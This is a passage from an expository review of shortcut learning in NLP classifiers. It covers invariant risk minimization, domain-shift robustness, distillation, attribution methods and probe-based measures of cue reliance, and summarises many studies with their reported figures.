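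Extractability describes a feature in a particular model, and measuring it requires repeated training. A related idea from 2026, feature strength, assigns each feature one number based on contests with other features. In each contest, two features coincide completely in the training data. For example, one class might be Spanish texts containing code and the other English prose. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code then shows whether it relies on language or on the presence of code. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, relies on language after fine-tuning on this data.

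Across 663 pairs of 37 features, the difference between the two features' strengths predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes, even when the pair hadn't been used to estimate the strengths. Language was among the strongest features. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn something else.

The rankings for probes and fine-tuned classifiers had a correlation of only 0.63. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it shifted the average activations. This relationship was much weaker for fine-tuned classifiers. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it, but hardly affected a probe. Results from frozen encoders may therefore not carry over to fine-tuned ones.

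Adding counterexamples helped the weaker feature, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed, so their experiments couldn't separate the two effects. If the number matters more, a developer with a large dataset may need counterexamples to make up only a tiny fraction of it.

### Training on data where the cue varies

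Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method that tries to remove shortcuts without being told what they are. It needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the cue's reliability differs. It adds a penalty whenever making the model's scores larger or smaller would improve the fit in one of the environments:

loss = Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

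Here Rₑ is the ordinary loss in environment e, f is the model's score, w is a multiplier fixed at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a name agrees with the label in 70% of reviews from one source and 90% from another. The best weight for the name by itself is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first source and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so any single weight incurs a penalty. A sentiment word that agrees with the label 80% of the time in both sources has the same best weight in each, 1.39, so using that weight incurs no penalty.

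Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on their frozen DistilBERT. They inserted a code word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of" throughout each text. The code word matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment, 90% in the other, and none in the reversed test data. They also changed 20% of the training labels at random.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, cue intact | IRM, cue intact | Ordinary training, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed |
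|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews (helpful or not) | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| News (four topics) | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Film plots (thriller or romance) | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |

Compared with ordinary training, IRM scored a few points lower when the cue was intact and 38 to 58 points higher when it was reversed. It also did better on reversed data when the cue arose instead from a hidden common cause or from biased selection of examples.

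However, Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The choice involves a trade-off. In their experiment with actors' names, IRM with λ = 100 narrowed the accuracy gap between reviews with agreeing and conflicting names from 29.6 points to 5.5, but lowered accuracy on untouched reviews by 4.3 points. With λ = 10, accuracy over all the test conditions was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the names kept most of their influence.

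IRM also needs environments in which the cue's reliability varies, because its penalty can't single out a cue that is equally reliable in all of them. Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM in WILDS, where the environments came from natural differences in the data.

### Reinforcement learning and hints in prompts

The preference for easily extracted features also appears when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the cue was the word "review" before the rating. GPT-2 earned high rewards on prompts with the cue but not the target once 5%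 of the training prompts were counterexamples. Across the tasks, the share of counterexamples needed ranged from zero for the easiest target to 50% for a hard one. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the design to tool-using agents. It plants irrelevant tags such as "[REFERENCE]" in training questions to study whether agents learn to associate a tag with a tool.

A cue in the prompt can also influence a language model that was not trained on that cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, added hints such as "I believe the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. On questions that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly without a hint, both models followed the hint more than half of the time, whether it named the correct answer or a different wrong answer.

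Gupta and colleagues then compared four ways of training the models to give the same answer with and without a hint. All four reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The researchers count this as a failure to be selective, but a model probably couldn't do much better on these questions. The hint contains no evidence and the model can't answer the questions on its own, so it has little basis for distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones.

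The methods' sensitivity to the hint's position is a clearer weakness. In training, the hint always came before the question. On test questions with the hint in that position, every method removed at least 80% of the tendency to follow wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, two methods removed only 14% to 28%. These two methods match the model's internal activations or its attention patterns with and without the hint. Testing only with the planted cue in its training position would not have revealed this weakness.

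### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted cues are usually cleaner and stronger than natural ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, "honestly" was in every five-star review and no one-star review, whereas a natural cue such as "Spielberg" appears in few film reviews. When they made "honestly" a fifth less frequent in training, its average contribution to BERT's score for five stars fell from 1.58 to 0.53. Completely reversing the association at test time also does more damage than making the cue uninformative.

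The reliability of the genuine features matters as much. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the share of random training labels while leaving the planted code words alone. With the cue reversed, ordinary training on the news data scored 80.7% when all the labels were correct, but 30.9% when a quarter of them were random. With correct labels, IRM at λ = 100 scored 73.3%, which was worse than ordinary training. How much a model relies on a shortcut in such an experiment depends partly on the experimenter's settings.

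Most of these experiments also plant one cue at a time, but natural data contains many weak cues that overlap with each other and with the meaning of the text.

Grunenwald and colleagues also ran an experiment with more natural data. The task was to use short biographies to tell two professions apart, and the cue was the person's gender, which the biographies already contained. They selected biographies so that gender matched the usual pattern for the profession in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other, reversed the pattern for testing, and added random label errors. For the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, ordinary training scored 28.3% and IRM 72.3%. For the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and nurse, the scores were 58.4% and 85.3%. DistilBERT's output layer relied more on gender when the professions were harder to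 tell apart by other means.

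## Accuracy on naturally different data

A classifier in use receives texts that differ from its training data in ways nobody planned. Researchers can imitate this by training a model on texts from one source and testing it on texts from another. They don't have to edit texts, plant cues or know in advance which cues are spurious. But two sources differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell why a model makes more errors.

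In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests on a bag-of-words model, several word2vec models and several contextual encoders. The word2vec models averaged the word vectors or passed them to an LSTM or a convolutional network, and a small network then made the prediction. The researchers fine-tuned the encoders in the usual way.

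### Film reviews from two sources

IMDB contains full-length reviews by members of the public, while SST contains short reviews by experts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained each model on one source and tested it on both. Each pair of figures in the table shows accuracy on the training source, then on the other source. The last column shows the average of the two drops, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on IMDB | Trained on SST | Average drop |
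|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9% → 78.3% | 80.6% → 73.9% | 7.2 |
| Averaged word2vec | 84.8% → 68.5% | 81.4% → 76.4% | 10.7 |
| word2vec LSTM | 89.9% → 63.7% | 87.5% → 78.0% | 17.9 |
| word2vec convolutional network | 91.0% → 83.0% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 6.2 |
| BERT | 91.8% → 87.6% | 91.9% → 87.5% | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa, large | 94.3% → 91.0% | 95.6% → 92.8% | 3.1 |

BERT and RoBERTa were the most robust, but robustness didn't rise steadily with model complexity. All three word2vec models lost more accuracy than the bag of words between IMDB and SST. The convolutional network lost only slightly more, but the averaged vectors lost about twice as much and the LSTM more than three times as much. The LSTM was 4 points more accurate than the bag of words on IMDB but almost 15 points less accurate on SST.

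Those two large drops may not be typical of averaging or LSTMs in general. When Hendrycks and colleagues used GloVe vectors instead of word2vec ones, the drop shrank from 16.3 points to 6.1 for the averaged vectors and from 26.3 to 11.4 for the LSTM. In the other direction, from SST to IMDB, averaged word2vec lost less than the bag of words.

### Is the new data harder?

A drop can also occur because the new texts are harder to classify, whatever the model learned. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish two kinds of drop:

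source drop = (trained on A, tested on A) − (trained on A, tested on B)

target drop = (trained on B, tested on B) − (trained on A, tested on B)

People usually report the source drop. The target drop compares the model with one of the same type trained on data from the new source.

The bag of words has a source drop of 7.6 points from IMDB to SST. But a bag-of-words model trained on SST gets 80.6% right there, so the target drop is 2.3 points. BERT's drop is about 4.3 points by either measure, so the bag of words did better by target drop. From SST to IMDB, the bag of words has a target drop of 12.0 points, and BERT's is again 4.3. SST seems to be harder for a model that counts words, perhaps because a short text contains fewer of them. Averaging the drops over both directions cancels out this difference in difficulty, and BERT's average drop is about 3 points smaller.

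Calderon and colleagues compared 21 models over more than 14,000 shifts. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty explained 83% of the variation in source drop for natural language inference, but only 34% for sentiment. Differences in difficulty also affect results for detectors of AI-written text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that a logistic regression fell from 95.5 to 76.5 when tested on a second benchmark, but detectors trained on that benchmark reached only about 80 on it.

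### Restaurants and sentence pairs

Hendrycks and colleagues also divided Yelp reviews by type of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese), which gives 12 pairs of different training and test cuisines. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of American and then Chinese restaurants. It also shows the average change in accuracy over all 12 pairs.

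| Model | American → Chinese | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 87.2% → 82.4% | −2.5 |
| Averaged word2vec | 85.6% → 80.4% | −2.4 |
| word2vec LSTM | 88.0% → 87.2% | −0.8 |
| word2vec convolutional network | 89.6% → 88.6% | −0.9 |
| DistilBERT | 90.0% → 91.8% | +0.6 |
| BERT | 90.8% → 91.0% | −0.8 |
| RoBERTa, large | 93.0% → 90.8% | −0.9 |

The LSTM that did badly on SST lost no more than BERT here. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 test reviews per cuisine and a standard error of more than a point, so DistilBERT's gain is probably chance. The bag of words and averaged word2vec did somewhat worse than the rest, but that doesn't show that they used shortcuts. They may have learned a spurious cue, such as the name of a dish that goes with praise, or they may have relied on words that do indicate sentiment but that reviewers of Chinese restaurants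 seldom use.

Contextual encoders have an advantage with rare words because they can split them into familiar pieces. But *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) found that the encoders still lose accuracy over time when new texts share little vocabulary with the training data.

The encoders' lead was largest at rating how similar two sentences are. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on image captions and tested them on video captions. From image to video captions, the correlation with human ratings (times 100) fell from 39.7 to 4.4 for the bag of words, from 75.7 to 38.3 for the word2vec LSTM, and from 91.8 to 89.5 for BERT. The simpler models were at a disadvantage, though, because they encoded each sentence separately and compared the results, while BERT's standard fine-tuning lets it read both sentences together.

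### Shortcuts that both sources share

BERT also did well when Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on the telephone conversations in MultiNLI. It got 81.4% of new telephone examples right and 82.3% of examples based on letters. These similar scores don't rule out shortcuts. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both genres under the same procedure, so a word such as "never" probably signals a contradiction in both. A shortcut that works equally well in both genres wouldn't lower accuracy on the letters. BERT did much worse on examples edited to change the correct label, which breaks such associations.

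Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this problem directly in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, by accuracy on five other datasets. They also ranked the models by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they compared accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut can solve with accuracy on those it can't.

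Agreement between the two rankings varied widely by dataset. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, it was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. It was 0.70 on SQuAD's own validation questions, so an in-distribution test was a better guide to shortcuts than two of the five outside datasets.

Štefánik and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on each outside dataset and found that it relied on the same kinds of shortcut. When the shortcuts didn't apply, accuracy fell by 15.3% for the model trained on TriviaQA, compared with 3.2% for the one trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing shortcuts in other models. The researchers couldn't find a property that explained both results.

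### Recognising unfamiliar text

A classifier that can't handle a text might at least give it a low confidence, so that a person can check it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with models trained on SST. They mixed SST test sentences with texts from five other sources, including newsgroup posts, news and image captions, and flagged any text that got a low confidence. They set the threshold to flag 95% of the texts from other sources, then measured the false-alarm rate, which is the share of SST sentences that were also flagged. Random scores would give a false-alarm rate of 95%.

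| Model | Mean false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4% |
| Averaged word2vec | 86.2% |
| word2vec LSTM | 92.2% |
| word2vec convolutional network | 66.9% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% |
| BERT | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa, large | 43.0% |

On newsgroup posts, the bag of words and averaged word2vec both had a false-alarm rate of 100%, which is worse than chance. They were often more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews. A long post can make an additive model confident because each of its many words contributes to the score, but length can't be the full explanation, since averaging removes its direct effect.

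This test is only loosely related to shortcuts. "Great" expresses approval even in a post about motorcycles, so a model that reacts to it there hasn't necessarily learned anything spurious. A film review that mentions Spielberg closely resembles the training data of a model that relies on his name, so low confidence wouldn't reveal that shortcut. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on film reviews from a new source, but it was no better than DistilBERT at recognising unfamiliar text.

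### Does distillation make a model less robust?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can reduce robustness. Their clearest evidence comes from reading-comprehension questions about news articles. DistilBERT trained on CNN articles scored 45.0% on CNN articles but 34.8% on Daily Mail articles, a drop of 10.2 points. BERT, trained the same way, fell from 53.2% to 46.7%, a drop of about 6.6 points.

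The difference disappears after accounting for the difficulty of the questions. DistilBERT scored only 36.7% on the Daily Mail questions even when it had trained on Daily Mail articles, so its target drop is 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for BERT. In the opposite direction, both models scored higher on the new source, DistilBERT by 7.2 points and BERT by 3.6. Each model loses about 1.5 points when averaged over both directions. DistilBERT also lost little elsewhere, dropping 1.9 points from telephone conversations to letters and showing no average loss on restaurant reviews.

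Tests aimed at a known shortcut provide better evidence. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and several smaller versions on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap. Two of the smaller models were the same size as DistilBERT but were trained without distillation. They also pruned BERT by removing the connections with the smallest weights.

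| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| BERT, 20% pruned | 87 million | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| BERT, 60% pruned | 44 million | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer model pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% |

On HANS, DistilBERT lost nearly all of BERT's small advantage over guessing (50%), but so did the two six-layer models without distillation. The smaller network therefore seems to be the main cause. Developers could easily miss such a drop by testing only on MultiNLI, since pruning a fifth of BERT's weights left its accuracy there intact but lowered its HANS accuracy by 4.3 points.

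Du and colleagues attribute more of the problem to compression itself. Results on a fact-checking dataset give this some support, since the model pretrained from scratch beat DistilBERT by 2.8 and 2.2 points on two tests designed to remove a shortcut. On PAWS, however, DistilBERT (34.6%) did about as well as BERT (34.7%). All the models were trained for only five passes through the data, about half of what BERT needed in Tu and colleagues' experiments. Smaller models might need even more, so the HANS figures may understate what they can learn.

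Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, repeated the comparison with BERT and T5 models of several sizes and with training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Their small models (students) learned the task itself from larger ones (teachers), whereas DistilBERT imitates BERT during pretraining. Students did worse than their teachers on out-of-distribution tests, and a larger teacher didn't reliably help. But on text, students and models of the same size trained without a teacher differed by at most about a point on these tests. Distillation raised in-distribution accuracy, which widened the gap between the two scores. Cheng and colleagues describe the students as more biased because of this wider gap, although the students' out-of-distribution accuracy had hardly changed.

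### Noisy labels and the choice of score

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) challenged the claim that pretrained encoders are more robust. They trained the same kinds of model on IMDB and SST reviews after randomly flipping some of the training labels, and left the evaluation labels unchanged. The table gives the highest accuracy they recorded for each model.

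| Model | No labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.6% | 64.7% |
| Averaged word2vec | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| word2vec LSTM | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| word2vec convolutional network | 89.5% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 91.4% | 80.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 94.9% | 88.7% |

Averaged word2vec lost only 0.23 points of accuracy, while BERT lost 11. For noise levels below 50%, Mishra and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the change in noise by the change in accuracy. Averaged word2vec scores about 130 for this step (30/0.23), compared with 4.8 for RoBERTa and 2.7 for BERT. The word2vec score is unstable because the change in accuracy is so small, and a further loss of 0.1 points would have lowered it to about 90.

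The models rank differently by accuracy than by how much their accuracy fell. RoBERTa got more reviews right with 30% of its labels flipped than averaged word2vec did with none flipped. A developer choosing a model for noisy data would normally care more about that than about which model changed least. But a second set of results from the same study puts RoBERTa at 69.8% with 30% flipped, averaged word2vec at 75.4% and the word2vec LSTM at 82.9%, so fine-tuning on noisy labels may succeed in some runs and fail in others. The results don't favour word presence by any measure, since the bag of words had the largest drop in the table.

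Label noise is also a different problem from a shortcut. Flipping 30% of the labels in the worked example would lower the sentiment word's agreement with them from 90% to 66% and the name's from 80% to 62%. Each cue would still favour the same label, and both would be as reliable as before in the test reviews. A model can lose accuracy by memorising the wrong labels without relying more on the name.

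### Recent comparisons of simple and large models

Not all later studies find that encoders transfer better. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) uses a popular fake-news dataset in which the genuine articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Because the two classes have different publishers, a model can separate them by house style alone. Verma removed duplicates and mentions of Reuters, then trained a linear classifier on TF-IDF features (single words and adjacent pairs) and fine-tuned DistilBERT. On a random split, the linear model had an F1 of 0.991 and DistilBERT 0.999.

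Verma then trained both models on some subject sections and tested them on others. The genuine articles were about politics in training and about world news in the test. DistilBERT labelled about 77% of the genuine articles as fake, and the linear model about 5%. Part of DistilBERT's failure came from a badly placed decision threshold. Its F1 was 0.26, and the best possible threshold would have raised it to 0.80, still below the linear model at 0.89. The linear model also had a higher average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, than DistilBERT in each of five training runs.

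DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training sections, so a developer following the usual procedure would have seen no sign of a problem. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem: a detector with a good AUROC that, at a practical threshold, labels most human-written text from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated.

Verma concludes that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut. That is plausible, because nothing in this data favors learning truth over style. But the new sections differed in topic as well as style, so DistilBERT may have learned to associate political coverage with genuine news. The study also covers only one small encoder. When Verma tested the models on short political statements from another dataset, both were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.56 for the linear model and 0.57 for DistilBERT.

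In some areas, the correct answers change over time. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models to predict the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases from 2008–2013 and tested them on cases from 2022 onwards. XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, fell from 67.2 to 46.9 in macro F1, and the larger XLM-R model fell from 68.2 to 41.0. In an earlier study by Ovcharov, a TF-IDF classifier had lost 27.9 points. Even a model trained on the recent cases scored only 60.3, so XLM-R's target drop is 13.4 points. Martial law had introduced new grounds for dismissing a claim, which even a model free of shortcuts couldn't have learned from the older cases.

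The TF-IDF classifier did far better than XLM-R within each period, averaging 79.8 against 63.4. This may be because it used more of each decision's text, since XLM-R was limited to 512 word pieces per decision and splits Ukrainian legal terms into three to five pieces each.

Here too, the comparison depends on whether one measures the drop in score or the final score. A version of XLM-R pretrained on legal texts lost only 11.2 points but ended at 37.9, below ordinary XLM-R. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found the same trade-off in *Drift Happens*, where frozen encoders declined more slowly over time than models trained on the task data but started from lower accuracy.

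Large language models can classify texts from a prompt, without training on a labelled dataset, so they can't learn that dataset's accidental associations, though they may have learned others in pretraining. In 2023, Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-4 four examples from one kind of review and tested it on another. Its sentiment score was 94.7, compared with 95.2 when the examples and test reviews were of the same kind. The best fine-tuned encoder fell from 95.5 to 91.7. For natural language inference, the encoder still did better on new domains, scoring 89.0 to GPT-4's 86.0.

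*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) more recently compared models that sort exam questions by the level of thinking they require, as defined by Bloom's taxonomy. On average over five datasets, a support vector machine with TF-IDF features fell from an F1 of 0.76 on the dataset it was trained on to 0.51 on the others, and BERT fell from 0.83 to 0.55. GPT-5 averaged 0.74 without any examples.

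Teachers disagree about these labels, and the same question can belong to different levels depending on what a course has covered. Some of the drop for BERT and the support vector machine must therefore come from differences in labelling conventions between datasets. GPT-5's average rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when Faraji and colleagues added selected questions and typical verbs from the dataset being tested to the prompt, which gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter.

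## Tracing a prediction to words inside the model

A test set can show that a model makes more errors when a cue misleads, but not which words led to a particular prediction. This is easy to find out for a word-presence model, because its score is a sum with one weight per word. BERT has no such weight for "spielberg", so researchers have to infer how much the name affected the prediction.

A word's weight doesn't show how often the word changes the prediction, even when the weight is easy to read. With a weight of 1.39, "Spielberg" turns a negative prediction into a positive one only if the other words in the review add up to a score between −1.39 and 0. If most reviews contain enough praise or criticism to fall outside that range, the name rarely changes the prediction. A developer can check by deleting the name from every review that mentions it and counting the predictions that change.

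Some methods for contextual encoders only measure quantities inside the trained network, such as how much attention a word gets. Others change a word, or a part of the network, and record what happens to the prediction. Without such a change, a high score for a word is only a sign that the prediction may depend on it.

### Four ways to score a word

Attribution methods, also called salience methods, score each word in a text by its contribution to one prediction. In the four common methods below, f is the model's score for a label and xᵢ is the input vector of word i.

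- The gradient norm is the length of ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures how sharply the score reacts to a slight change in the word's vector.
- Gradient times input is (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ, a rough estimate of how much the score would fall if the vector shrank to zero.
- Integrated gradients moves the text in small steps from a neutral baseline b, such as a row of blank markers, to the real text. It averages the gradients along the way and takes the dot product with xᵢ − bᵢ.
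- LIME hides random sets of words, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model that predicts them from which words were still visible.

LIME in effect fits a small model that predicts the encoder's output from which words are present in variants of a single text. It is the only one of the four methods that removes words, but a text with many words missing may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

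An attribution method can be exact for one kind of model and useless for another. In a linear classifier on averaged word2vec vectors, the gradient is w/n for every word, so the gradient norm is the same for "masterpiece" and "the". Gradient times input gives (w · eᵢ)/n, which is exactly what the word adds to the score. Deeper networks have no exact per-word contribution of this kind, and the methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence for which a BERT sentiment classifier gave the name "eastwood" the highest score by gradient norm and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who suspected a shortcut would learn little from these conflicting scores.

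### Checking the scores against a planted shortcut

To find out which method to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training texts, so that they knew in advance which words a model was using. In one version, a single nonsense word determined the label. In a more complex version, they inserted two nonsense words into some texts and set the label by which came first. They also put just one of the two words into other texts without changing the label, so that neither word was informative by itself.

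The trained models correctly classified at least 99.7% of test texts that contained the shortcut. Models trained on the original data correctly classified 50% of the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The researchers then measured precision, the share of top-scoring words that were planted (counting the top one for a single-word shortcut and the top two for a pair). The table gives their results for short film-review sentences. The LSTM used GloVe vectors.

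| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

When the shortcut was a pair of words, the best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, and vice versa. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because connections let information skip past its layers. With the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-word shortcuts in full-length IMDB reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when two words had to occur together.

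Small choices in computing a score had equally large effects. For the ordered pair in BERT, averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision from 1.00 to 0.42. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from the blank marker to the padding marker lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.14.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a shorter account of the same experiments, recommends the gradient norm for checking BERT classifiers that read a single text. That seems right for a cue that determines the label by itself, though each result comes from one training run. The experiments don't cover cues that only shift the score slightly, as natural cues such as a director's name usually do. The gradient norm also has no sign, so it can't show which label a word favours. Some word will always rank highest, even if the model uses no shortcut.

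### Counting predictions that rest on label-associated words

Attribution scores can be combined with word counts to estimate how common shortcuts are. Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three other encoders on eight datasets. They took the three words with the highest integrated gradients in each text and compared them with the words most strongly tied to the predicted label, as measured by

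LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Local mutual information favours words that are both frequent and predictive. If top-scoring words were also in the top 5% on this measure, the prediction counted as using a shortcut. By that standard, BERT used shortcuts in 66.7% of its judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical, 88.9% of its sentiment predictions and 97.2% of its predictions of news topics.

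These figures are far too high as estimates of shortcut use. One of Bihani and Rayz's examples of a shortcut is the word "awesome" in "This is awesome!", which is a genuine cue by the all-else-equal test. A sentiment classifier that worked perfectly would still give high scores to words like this one. Bihani and Rayz also didn't remove words to see whether the predictions changed, so the count combines a correlation in the data with a correlation in the model.

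### Searching for cues with attention

A developer who doesn't know which cues to look for needs a method that searches the whole vocabulary. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) built one for BERT in three steps.

The method first used attention scores to trace predictions to words. BERT bases its prediction on the final vector of the classification marker, which combines information from all the words, weighted by their attention scores. The method multiplied each word's score by the predicted probability, averaged the results over all the texts that contained the word, and lowered the scores of rare words. The resulting list included "terrific" and "heartfelt" as well as any spurious cues.

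Next, they ran the same model on a second dataset and looked for words that were important in only one of the two. "Good" matters in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews. "Ambitious" also matters only in film reviews, but it is a genuine cue there, so as a last step they replaced each remaining word with similar ones, assuming that swapping a genuine cue would hardly affect predictions. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

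Three annotators judged whether each word on the lists determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious.

| Reviews | After attention | After comparing datasets | After swapping words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

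Attention alone was a poor guide to spurious cues in film reviews, where word swaps contributed most to identifying them. Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference. Annotators could confirm that "burgers" doesn't determine whether a review is positive, but not that BERT relied on the word. Word swaps help test whether it did, because they change the input. But a clumsy swap can also confuse a model by producing ungrammatical text, such as "keep loaf I made fresh."

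Wang and colleagues then hid the confirmed words and trained BERT again. Accuracy on reviews from other sources changed by at most 1.4 points, and accuracy on kitchen reviews that contained such words stayed at 99.15%. Either BERT had relied little on most of these words, or it learned to rely on other parts of the text instead.

### What fine-tuning does to a word's neighbours

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of a shortcut in RoBERTa's vectors. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model each vocabulary word on its own and found which other words had the most similar final vectors.

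Fine-tuning pulled "movie" and "book", two neutral words that used to be close together, towards opposite ends of the sentiment scale. The neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled" afterwards. The neighbours of "book" changed from words such as "library" to "perfect" and "remarkable".

Chew and colleagues measured this with a spurious score. A reference model, trained on reviews without the selection, estimates the probability of a positive label for each of a word's 100 nearest neighbours. The score is the average change in those probabilities between the old neighbours and the new ones:

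score = (1/K) Σ |f*(old neighbour i) − f*(new neighbour i)|, with K = 100

"Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on ordinary ones. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, although it had been one of the closest neighbours of "movie". So the association didn't spread to "film", presumably because that word still occurred in reviews with both labels.

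This result may be weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's final vectors mainly separate positive from negative texts. If the model classifies the one-word text "movie" as negative, its vector has to end up near those of other negative texts. Genuine sentiment words that the pretrained network hadn't already separated would move in the same way, so using the score requires a person to decide which movements are mistakes.

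A low score doesn't prove that a model avoids shortcuts, either. Chew and colleagues reduced the score for "movie" to 2.28 by penalising changes in the word vectors during fine-tuning, and they report that accuracy on ordinary reviews came close to accuracy on the selected ones. Freezing the encoder makes the score zero by definition. Yet Grunenwald and colleagues' frozen DistilBERT relied heavily on the names of actors, because its output layer could detect them in the unchanged vectors.

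### When the directions for cue and label line up

A probe can often recover a cue that a model doesn't use. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, suggests comparing two probes instead of relying on the success of one. At each layer, Singh fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label and another that predicts the cue, and defined their entanglement as

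|cos(w_label, w_cue)|

where each w is a probe's weight vector. A value near 0 means the network stores the two properties along separate directions, and a value near 1 means that moving towards the cue also moves towards the label.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with one of three cues. Singh added two of the cues to film-review sentences. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third cue was the natural overlap between premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI. When 99% of the training sentences followed the capitals pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the pattern, and entanglement in the deeper layers was high. With the speaker labels, the probes still detected the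 cue easily, but entanglement stayed low.

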